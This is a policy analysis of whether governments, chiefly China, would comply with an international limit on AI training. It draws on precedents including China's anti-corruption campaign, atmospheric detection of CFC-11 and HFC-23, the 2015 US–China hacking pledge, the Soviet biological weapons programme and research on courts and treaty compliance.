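The campaign is strong evidence that a Chinese leadership can punish powerful people severely over a long period. No independent court made Xi pursue Zhou Yongkang or continue the campaign after the first wave of arrests. For comparison, in 2025 American courts did not stop Donald Trump from pausing enforcement of the US ban on bribing foreign officials. Wang and Dickson (2021) compared surveys from before and during the campaign and argue that the investigations weakened support for the Party by showing citizens how corrupt officials were.

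Xi gained a great deal from the anti-corruption campaign, which removed officials he did not trust, opened posts for people he did, and made everyone else more careful to please him. A limit on AI training would bring him fewer of these benefits and might help American companies overtake Chinese ones. Beijing has shown that it can keep up pressure on officials, but other governments would need a separate reason to think it would do so for an AI agreement.

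Even the heavy pressure of the anti-corruption campaign has not stopped corruption, since inspectors still punish nearly a million people a year. A limit on dangerous AI training would need higher compliance, because a single company could defeat it.

### Favourites and unwelcome reports

The discretion that let Xi pursue Zhou could also let him protect a favoured AI developer. The land discounts show that officials favoured well-connected companies and that the officials' careers benefited. The drop in the discounts and the fall of the generals suggest that such protection was fragile. A developer close to Xi could therefore be either unusually safe or the next target, and foreign governments would have little way of knowing which. Chinese officials may not know either, because *Decline of Factions* argues that those below the top have no reliable way to judge what the purge is really aimed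 at.

It is harder to test whether the leadership would punish an inspector for reporting unwelcome facts. Disciplinary bodies opened cases against 4,119 of their own staff in 2025, according to Yang (2026). Many of them may well have taken bribes, and we cannot tell from the total whether others had annoyed a superior. An inspector facing a false accusation would clearly have little protection, for the same reasons as any other official. Zhu and Zhang also found that local Party secretaries had substantial control over the pay and promotion of local discipline inspectors. Beijing has since given higher-level commissions more say over appointments, which should help inspectors who offend city leaders, but not those who offend the central leadership.

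People outside the state take a greater risk. In January 2014, while the campaign was catching thousands of officials, a Beijing court sentenced the legal activist Xu Zhiyong to four years in prison. He had organised a movement that called on officials to disclose their assets. The leadership wanted to punish corruption but also to control who could raise the subject.

### Reporting a laboratory

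Suppose a city official suspects that a local laboratory is breaking a training limit. Reporting it would anger the city's leaders and set the official's career back by 3 units. Hiding a known violation would set it back by 10 if Beijing found out, so hiding is better for the official than reporting if the chance of discovery is below 30 per cent. The official could also choose not to test the suspicion. If Beijing punishes ignorance less than concealment, with a loss of 4, not testing is the best choice until the chance of discovery reaches 75 per cent. Harsher penalties for concealment alone would make this worse. Beijing would have to punish officials who skipped a required test about as severely as those who hid the result.

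Company employees could complain to disciplinary bodies, which received 3.5 million letters, visits and other submissions in the first nine months of 2026, including 847,000 accusations of wrongdoing. These bodies mainly police officials and Party members, so an engineer at a private laboratory could more easily report an official who had protected the company than the training run itself. They also pursue businesspeople who pay bribes, and opened cases against 29,000 bribe-givers in the same period. Jönsson (2026) describes a recent rise in investigations of business leaders, which could make managers more afraid of a complaint.

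An engineer who reported a forbidden training run would be fairly safe if Beijing had not known about the run and wanted it stopped. If the leadership had secretly approved the run, the same report could look like a leak of state secrets, especially if it reached a foreign government. The engineer would have to guess which was true before speaking. This seriously weakens any plan to use whistleblowers to check an AI agreement, because they would be in most danger when the state itself was cheating.

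## Treaty records: cases where such states had international obligations

China's rules on pollution, food and corruption are domestic commitments. It has also made commitments to other governments, and outsiders have been able to check some of them. The most encouraging case is CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. China had agreed to ban it, but some factories there broke the ban. Foreign scientists detected the violations, which then largely stopped.

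### How scientists noticed the CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under later amendments, every country had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), such as CFC-11, for most uses by 2010. Richer countries pay into a fund that helps developing countries comply, and the fund granted China $150 million to close its CFC plants. China reported that it had closed them in 2007.

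Each government reports its own production, but scientists can estimate the world's emissions without those reports. CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and breaks down slowly, over an average of about 57.5 years. The calculation is roughly

*emissions = yearly change in the total + total ÷ 57.5.*

In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held about 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11, so about 97,000 tonnes should have broken down each year. The total was shrinking by only about 24,000 tonnes a year, which implies annual emissions of about 73,000 tonnes. Old refrigerators and building foam still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been declining.

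Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) did this calculation in more detail in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They estimated that annual emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes (±5,000), from an average of 54,000 between 2002 and 2012 to 67,000 between 2014 and 2016, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

Changes in the winds could have had a similar effect by carrying less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues tested this with climate models and found that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. But the winds could not explain why the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to new emissions in the north. Polluted autumn air from eastern Asia that reached the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also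 contained extra CFC-11, which it had not before 2013.

Demolished buildings were an unlikely source. Old foam would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier, and demolition should have raised emissions first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

### Shandong, Hebei and the response

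A global total cannot show which country is responsible, so scientists used two monitoring stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When CFC-11 levels rose there, the scientists used weather data to simulate where the air had come from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers placed the source mainly in Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. Nobody located the rest of the increase, because much of the world has no station close enough.

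In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had also reported, after investigating on site, that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. The environment ministry began nationwide inspections that year. By the time Rigby and colleagues published their study, the authorities had closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The plants officials publicly reported closing could account for only a small part of the gas scientists had measured. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang sent the head of one foam-materials company to prison for ten months.

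CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) puts eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average and also below the pre-2013 level. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

The publicity may not have been the only cause of the decline. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself, so production had probably begun to decline in 2017 or 2018, possibly before Montzka and colleagues published anything. Central environmental inspectors were in Shandong in August and September 2017 and may have deterred some illegal producers without looking for CFC-11. The improvement seems to have lasted for at least one related gas, since *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues,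 2026) reports evidence of a successful phase-out.

### Why the CFC-11 case went well

The measurements came from abroad, so neither local officials nor Beijing could edit them. The scientists named two provinces as the source, so Beijing knew where to look and could not easily suggest that the gas came from elsewhere. The treaty's members also meet every year, so Chinese diplomats repeatedly faced the same questions. Since 1992, the treaty has had a formal procedure for countries that fail to comply, but the other members never formally declared China in breach.

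Beijing also had very little to lose by enforcing the ban. The violators were mostly small, obscure companies that could buy legal substitutes, and their foam had no strategic value. The central government appears to have wanted compliance all along but lacked the capacity to police thousands of foam makers. Foreign scientists partly filled this gap.

Even so, detection was slow. The extra emissions began around 2013, Montzka and colleagues reported them in 2018, and Rigby and colleagues traced them in 2019. Meanwhile, manufacturers had put most of the new gas into foam. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11* estimates that in 2019 eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more unreleased CFC-11 than before the violations. The ozone layer can tolerate such a delay because the damage builds up slowly and depends on the total released, but detection after five years would be far too late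 to stop a forbidden AI training run.

### HFC-23: two dozen factories and a missing 10,000 tonnes

The same kind of measurement has not settled a dispute over HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22 (a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon). HFC-23 does not harm the ozone layer, but a tonne of it warms the climate about as much as 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which has bound China since September 2021, requires countries to destroy it "to the extent practicable". IGSD (2024), an environmental law institute, describes a Chinese rule from the same month that bans factories from releasing HFC-23 and makes them pause production if they can neither destroy nor store it.

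Reported and measured emissions of HFC-23 agreed well for about twenty years. In the last part of that period, a United Nations scheme let companies in developing countries sell carbon credits for destroying the gas, and outside auditors checked how much they destroyed. By 2010, factories in the scheme, mostly in China, were destroying nearly 10,000 tonnes a year. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report by the treaty's scientific panel, shows the gap between reported and measured emissions growing from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15,000 tonnes a year by 2019. During those years, developing countries reported destroying over 15,000 tonnes more, but measured emissions rose instead of falling. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) recorded the panel's remark that the growth in the gap corresponded to the amounts China reported destroying.

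The timing suggests that some factories reported destroying gas they had released. The market for the credits ended in 2015, and the audits ended with it. From then until 2019, Beijing paid factories a subsidy for each tonne they destroyed, so they still had a reason to exaggerate. But nobody has proved that any factory made false reports. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the treaty's technical panel told delegates that any link with the end of the credit market would be speculative.

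The gap has narrowed since 2019. Eastern China's HFC-23 emissions fell from about 8,000 tonnes that year to 5,600 in 2023, give or take 700, while China reported 902 tonnes for the whole country in 2023. It also reported generating 19,200 tonnes of the gas, so by its own figures about 5 per cent escaped. If the 5,600 tonnes all came from the same factories, the true share was about 29 per cent.

China is responsible for only part of the gap. Eastern China accounts for about 40 per cent of it, and scientists have not located most of the rest. They have no recent regional measurements for India, Russia, Mexico, Argentina or the United States. India reports zero emissions from its five plants, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

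The latest figures show little change. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) puts measured global emissions at about 14,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024. Reported emissions and other known sources account for 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. China reported 938 tonnes for 2024. The panel cannot explain a difference of about 10,000 tonnes and questions whether countries' reports are complete.

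A factory could file a false report unintentionally. In the panel's example, an operator checks the main vent four times a year. If the gas is going to the incinerator each time, the operator will report zero emissions and miss whatever escapes at other times. Only inspections of individual factories could show whether this is happening, and the panel leaves those to the operators and national authorities. Its terms of reference also forbid it to judge how well a country's regulations work.

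Lack of capacity is a poor explanation. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that China has only about two dozen of these factories, and that a properly run incinerator destroys 99.9 per cent of the gas at little cost. Beijing could put an inspector in each one. It may not know which factories are at fault, or it may prefer not to find out, since it would then have to correct figures it has already given other governments. Yuan Liu, who works on the Montreal Protocol at a centre under China's environment ministry, told Undark (2023) that the ministry was looking into the problem.

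Other governments have not pressed hard either. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, they encouraged each other to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them. Most of the HFC-23 gap remains even though the measurements have been public for years, whereas outside measurement appeared to be sufficient in the CFC-11 case.

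### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a promise about conduct that is much harder to observe than a gas. They announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, which both countries intended to continue. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking the year before and was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, so Xi had a clear reason to make a concession.

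The American security company FireEye recorded a fall in break-ins by suspected Chinese groups, from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But the fall began in 2014, before the promise. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably made it riskier for military hackers to steal secrets for companies on the side. American officials later concluded that much of the work had moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so more careful hacking would also have lowered its count.

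In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets from dozens of companies while working with China's Ministry of State Security, and Beijing denied the allegations.

To prove that China had broken its promise, the United States had to show who the hackers worked for and why they took the files. Even perfect information about the break-ins would not have settled this, because a stolen jet engine design helps both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer, so a government can always say it wanted the design for military purposes. The main problem at first was therefore that breaches were hard to observe. China's willingness to keep its promise probably became a problem too after the two countries began a trade war in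 2018, because China no longer had much American goodwill to lose.

### A treaty that Moscow broke from the start

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a much worse case, because the central government ran it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or keeping such weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies. The convention does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

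While the convention was coming into force, the Soviet leadership expanded its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and came to employ tens of thousands of people. The cover worked well because making vaccines requires much of the same equipment as making weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this a year later, but it could not visit the site, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet story plausible. Convincing evidence of the wider biological weapons programme came only in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and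 British governments then challenged Mikhail Gorbachev in private, but the work continued until the Soviet Union broke up. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Soviet state could have complied, but its leaders did not want to, and the treaty gave outsiders almost no means of finding out. More inspectors in Moscow or stricter punishment of local officials would have made no difference, since the officials were carrying out orders. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although Richard Nixon had ended the US programme in 1969. Without inspections, the US government could not convince them otherwise.

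A country with an independent judiciary may still oppose inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that they would expose business and defence secrets without catching determined cheats. American AI companies could make the same argument.

### Foreign inspectors in Chinese nuclear plants

China's civilian nuclear industry has accepted foreign inspectors and reviewers for decades, though its regulator is not independent of the government. Safeguards inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, while safety reviewers assess whether an accident is likely.

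China has had a narrow safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1989. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and the IAEA has inspected only a few of them. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an additional agreement that gives the IAEA more information. Neither agreement limits how many weapons China builds. China has therefore shown that it can host foreign inspectors competently, but not that it would let them check something it wanted to hide.

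China has also stopped reporting its stocks of civilian plutonium to the IAEA. It used to do so every year, as several other countries do, but its last report covered 2016. It has since been building reactors that could produce plutonium suitable for weapons. No court or treaty required the reports, so China could stop sending them.

China's nuclear safety record is more encouraging. The regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, is part of the environment ministry, and the state also owns the companies that run the reactors. An international team reviewed the regulator in 2010 and recommended more staff, more money and firmer legal independence. A second team found in 2016 that China had acted on most of the advice. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half while officials checked the existing ones. China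 now has more than 50 reactors and has had no serious accident at any of them.

Beijing wants safe reactors because an accident would kill Chinese citizens, frighten the public and probably halt an industry the state has invested in heavily. Foreign reviewers were helping it do something it already wanted to do, so it has not seriously lacked the will or the capacity in recent years.

Openness is still incomplete. In 2021 fuel rods were damaged at the Taishan plant in Guangdong, which a French company had helped build. The public learned about it from CNN, which had obtained a letter from the French company asking the US government for permission to provide technical help. Chinese officials then confirmed the damage and said it was within safe limits. The operator later shut the reactor down for repairs. Foreigners found out because a foreign supplier was involved, much as New Zealand learned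 about the contaminated milk because Fonterra owned a stake in Sanlu.

### Which case an AI agreement would resemble

The answer depends on what the agreement covers and who might break it.

| Case | Where the problem lay | AI promise it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Capacity: Beijing could not police small producers | A rule on published models, which anyone can test |
| HFC-23 | Observability at each factory, and possibly will | A training limit on which known developers report |
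| Commercial hacking | Observability, later also will | The 2026 understanding on military AI |
| Soviet biological weapons | Will, hidden by poor observability | A ban on training that a government secretly breaks |
| Chinese nuclear industry | Little trouble with safety, limited access for safeguards | Foreign visits to data centres that China declares |

The hacking promise is arguably a good comparison because it involved the same two governments and also concerned software. It depended on words such as "knowingly", much as the understanding that Bessent described in November depends on what counts as a "major military operation". If the two leaders sign a short political statement on AI with no way to check it, there would probably be some early improvement with several possible causes, followed by an argument about whether the improvement was real.

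Those who hope for more can point to nuclear safety. If Chinese leaders believe that a runaway AI system would threaten them too, they may welcome foreign advice on preventing one. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by researchers from China and other countries, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation of this kind and look for AI promises specific enough to check. But unlike making reactors safer, limiting AI training might weaken China relative to the United States. The nuclear comparison therefore suits agreements on testing and accident prevention better than agreements to limit AI development.

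HFC-23 is the closest precedent for a limit on AI training if the likely violator is a company. In both cases, Beijing deals with at most a couple of dozen well-known sites, companies report their own figures, and compliance is technically easy. The precedent is discouraging because Beijing has not closed the gap between reported and actual HFC-23 emissions, even though the gas has little strategic value. AI training would also be harder to check, since scientists can measure all the HFC-23 in the atmosphere and see that some is missing from the reports, whereas nobody has an equivalent total for AI training.

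If Beijing itself might approve the violation, the Soviet biological weapons programme is the better precedent. AI laboratories, like vaccine plants, have legitimate uses that can hide forbidden ones, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong motive to cheat first. An AI programme should be harder to hide, though, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building. AI researchers also change jobs and talk to foreign colleagues far more than Soviet weapons scientists could. But a government training a forbidden model might need to keep it secret for only a few months, whereas the Soviet Union had to keep its secret for years to benefit from it.

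## Cross-country comparisons: whether independent courts make states keep agreements

Each treaty case covers one government in one situation, so the cases cannot show whether a state with independent courts would have behaved better. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many countries that made the same promise. The promise they have studied most closely concerns foreign currency.

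### Paying foreign bills

A country that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promises to let people buy foreign currency to pay for imports or interest on foreign debts. Governments that run short of dollars are tempted to ration them instead. Accepting Article VIII is voluntary but permanent. The IMF rarely punishes a breach, but it publishes every member's restrictions, so outsiders can see when one occurs.

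Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied which countries kept this promise between 1982 and 1995. She measured the rule of law on a six-point scale that a risk-analysis firm produced for investors. Other things being equal, a country with a high score (5.7) was 45 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than one with a low score (2.3). Democracy made no measurable difference. A capable bureaucracy made breaches more likely, because rationing currency takes skilled officials. China's bureaucracy could likewise help Beijing enforce an AI agreement or cheat on it.

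This result does not isolate the effect of courts, because a country's score also depends on sound political institutions and orderly changes of leader. Simmons thinks governments that investors trusted had more to lose by breaking a rule; she doesn't argue that judges ordered finance ministries to comply. The behaviour of neighbouring countries mattered even more than the rule of law, which suggests that governments worry less about a breach when others are committing the same one.

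There were many exceptions. Italy restricted payments from 1975 to 1982 and Britain until 1971, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates complied fully up to 1997. The Gulf states earned so many dollars from oil that they could easily keep the promise. China, which accepted Article VIII in December 1996, was one of 46 recent joiners that still had restrictions, along with India and Poland.

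### Who signs in the first place

Simmons also estimated that, in similar economic conditions, the probability of restrictions was 69 per cent for countries that had accepted Article VIII and 87 per cent for countries that had not. This gap may arise because governments sign only what they already intend to do.

A made-up example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose 50 willing governments would follow a rule 90 per cent of the time without a treaty, and 50 reluctant ones would follow it 30 per cent of the time. Forty of the willing governments and ten of the reluctant ones sign a treaty.

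| | Willing governments | Reluctant governments | Compliance if the treaty has no effect | Compliance if it adds 10 points for each signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 40 | 10 | 78% | 88% |
| Did not sign | 10 | 40 | 42% | 42% |

Signatories would comply much more often than non-signatories even if the treaty had no effect. If the treaty raises compliance by 10 points, the gap between the two groups is 46 points, more than four times the treaty's effect. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as income, but they can't directly measure a state's willingness to comply.

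Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's data with this problem in mind. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But the share of signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent in the four years before signing, partly because the IMF mainly encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. In a statistical model that allows for unmeasured willingness to comply, Article VIII reduced the chance of new restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its old ones, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that the treaty mostly screened out governments that would not have complied.

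Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments already likely to comply and constrain them after they sign. A government may sign in good faith, face a crisis years later and keep its promise because it has staked its reputation on it. Governments may also change their policies early because they plan to sign, in which case von Stein's method underestimates the treaty's effect.

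Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in Von Stein's model. It included a variable that was positive only for countries that had already signed, so the model predicted signature almost perfectly in over 1,200 cases and could not produce reliable estimates. Von Stein had also changed several other things along with the allowance for selection. When Simmons and Hopkins kept those the same and changed only that allowance, the first-year effect fell from 13.7 points to 9.8.

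Simmons and Hopkins make a good case that von Stein overstated the problem, but their preferred method is less convincing on the central point. They matched signatories with similar non-signatories and got results close to Simmons's original ones. However, matching only accounts for measured differences, and two countries with the same income and trade may still have finance ministers with very different intentions.

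If signing mainly screens out governments that don't intend to comply, a signature is better evidence of a government's intentions when signing requires a large sacrifice. The modest US–China outcomes of 2026 required very little of either government, so even one that didn't intend to comply could have accepted them. Either government would reveal more about its intentions by halting a valuable training programme before signing.

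Treaties may also work better for money than for most other subjects. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed evidence from many fields. According to the summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, treaties often fell short outside trade and finance, and enforcement mechanisms were the design feature most likely to improve them. An AI agreement would have no equivalent of the investors who watch exchange controls and can move their money elsewhere.

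### When the victim can sue

Courts play a more direct part in human rights. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, studied how likely states were between 1987 and 2000 to ratify the UN Convention against Torture without reservations and then torture people. On one measure of how effective a country's courts were, the probability that it ratified and tortured systematically was 68 per cent with the weakest courts and 49 per cent with the strongest. Across five measures of courts and two of torture, seven of the ten combinations showed a statistically significant fall in this probability as courts became more effective.

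Powell and Staton also expected states with strong courts to avoid ratifying, since their judges might hold them to the treaty, but only one of the five measures supported this. The idea remains plausible for some subjects. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue similarly that democratic leaders expect political damage at home if they break a binding environmental treaty, so they have a reason to prefer softer ones. Reluctance to sign a binding AI agreement could therefore mean that a government takes such agreements seriously.

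More recent work looks at what happens after an international court rules against a state. *Domestic Politics and the Effectiveness of Regional Human Rights Courts* argues that leaders are more likely to change their policies if they expect powerful national judges to carry out the ruling. But *Courts Resisting Courts*, a study of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, challenges the assumption that autonomous national courts improve compliance and identifies them as a particular source of resistance.

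A ban on torture is well suited to enforcement by courts because torture has a victim with a clear right to sue. A forbidden training run may injure nobody until the model is misused, perhaps in another country. Courts would therefore probably do less to enforce a limit on AI training than the evidence on torture suggests.

### Differences among autocracies

Cooperation also varies among states without independent courts. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) used a large database of news reports about how governments treated each other, and found that single-party states cooperated more than personal dictatorships did. They attribute this to single-party leaders answering to a party elite, having less freedom to change policy and being easier for outsiders to understand. Their data cover cooperative acts in general, so a government could score well by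 holding friendly meetings and still break its agreements.

Chyzh looked at treaties more directly in a 2014 conference paper and found that most kinds of autocracy were about as credible as democracies. The exception was "bossism", in which one person dominates a ruling party. Bosses were more likely than democracies to enter agreements but less reliable in keeping them. China's single-party system is therefore less reassuring now that Xi Jinping has moved it toward personal rule. His eagerness to sign an agreement would be weak evidence that China would comply.

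Researchers have not settled whether autocracies comply less overall than democracies. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev wrote in 2025 that nobody had investigated the question systematically. They planned to show hypothetical treaties to 2,000 senior officials in ten countries. They expected officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies, but by a smaller margin when a treaty was mainly technical. A limit on computing power would look technical, but officials in Beijing and Washington would also see it as a question of national power.

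### The American accord and its deadlines

The United States has independent courts, but they can do little to enforce its main agreement on frontier AI because it is voluntary. AI companies signed the agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

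If one of these companies doesn't hire an auditor, nobody can ask a judge to make it hire one. Courts could still punish a company for lying. For example, shareholders could sue a listed company that told investors it had an auditor when it had none. Apart from that, the accord binds American companies about as loosely as the December 2024 pledges bind Chinese ones.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. But only the state's attorney general, an elected official, can sue for the penalties, so a citizen who thinks a developer has ignored its framework has to persuade the attorney general to act.

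### A law that prosecutors set aside

A binding law doesn't guarantee enforcement either. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new investigations under the act for 180 days, unless the attorney general made an exception. He argued that the way prosecutors had been applying the act put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. Yet the United States belongs to an OECD convention against foreign bribery, and Article 5 forbids members to let national economic interest influence enforcement. In June 2025 the department resumed new investigations under guidelines that gave priority to cases involving drug cartels, national security or harm to American competitors.

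China might fear something similar from an AI agreement. The United States could agree to a limit, pass a law to carry it out, and then stop enforcing the law because American companies were falling behind.

No court stopped the pause, and it is hard to see who could have asked one to, because American courts have held that the act gives private parties no right to sue. But the act remained law, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a company that paid a bribe in 2025 could still face them under the next president. That gives cautious companies a reason to keep obeying the act while the current government neglects it.

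In Britain, campaigners did get a court hearing over the same convention. In 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia after Saudi officials threatened to end cooperation against terrorism. Two campaign groups sued, and a lower court found the decision unlawful, but in 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that ruling. The lawsuit made the government explain in public why it had given in, but did not revive the investigation.

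### When an American agency declines to act

Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, judges generally leave decisions not to enforce to the agency. But a court may step in if the law says when the agency must act, or if the agency has given up enforcement so completely that it has abandoned its duty. In *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court ordered officials to start proceedings against segregated colleges and schools that were still receiving federal money.

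Plaintiffs must also show that the failure to enforce harms them in a way a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Texas and Louisiana could not challenge federal priorities for arresting immigrants, although they said the policy cost them money. Someone who feared an unsafe AI model would probably find it harder to show harm than the states did.

Congress can partly solve this problem by letting citizens sue violators. Under the Clean Water Act, someone affected by pollution can give 60 days' notice and then sue the polluter, unless the government is already doing so. Congress has not created a similar right for frontier AI. Such a right would make an American AI rule easier for foreigners to rely on, since a friendly regulator could no longer protect a company by doing nothing.

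### Europe moves its deadline

The European Union has independent courts and a binding AI law, the AI Act of 2024. The act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to move the date to December 2027 for most of these uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

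Courts could not have preserved the original date, because the institutions that set it were free to change it. But those institutions had to change it openly, so anyone could read the proposal, lobby against it and see the new dates. A Chinese regulator could get much the same result by leaving the rule in place and not inspecting anyone, and foreign governments might take years to notice.

The delay is also weaker evidence about frontier AI than it first seems, because it did not change the separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. The Commission has wide discretion over how to use that power, and outsiders have little recourse under EU law when it chooses not to act. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a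 private company could not make the Commission take a member state to court for breaking EU law.

### What courts add

Courts are most useful when a legislature has already created a duty and someone has the right to enforce it. A company or citizen can then demand documents, challenge a regulator's reasons for not acting, or sue a violator directly. China offers weaker versions of some of these remedies, but a plaintiff there cannot expect a judge to overrule the leadership on an issue it cares about.

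Courts can also help an obligation survive a change of government, though not forever. After the Environmental Protection Agency lost *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007, it formally found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding supported limits on car emissions throughout Trump's first term. The agency revoked it in February 2026, and opponents of the revocation went back to court. The finding had lasted just over 16 years, and China would gain a lot from an American AI rule that lasted as long.

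Even independent courts may not enforce an international commitment that lawmakers never enacted. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation to review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners, but it refused to make Texas carry out the reviews because Congress had not turned the obligation into domestic law. Courts could refuse to enforce an AI treaty for the same reason if no legislation implemented it.

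Courts do not usually stop governments from withdrawing from agreements either. When Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing, he also ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan, a decision that mainly benefited China. Members of Congress sued to save the treaty, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979).

### Promises that change with the president

Chinese officials and scholars often complain, with good reason, that American promises last only until the next administration. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, to which China was also a party, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

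AI policy has been just as unstable. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about very large training runs and to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. If China had accepted a matching duty in return, it would have been the only side still keeping the agreement.

The wider pattern also partly supports the complaint. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues) reports that research has consistently found democracies more willing than autocracies to join international organisations, but that several democracies have recently wavered while authoritarian states have increased their commitments. But joining an organisation is much easier than obeying a burdensome rule, so China's enthusiasm for new AI bodies doesn't show that it would accept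 limits on its own developers.

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, while the American presidency has changed parties three times. This makes Chinese policy steadier as long as Xi holds to it, but he could also change his mind and end a commitment without an election, a vote or any announcement.

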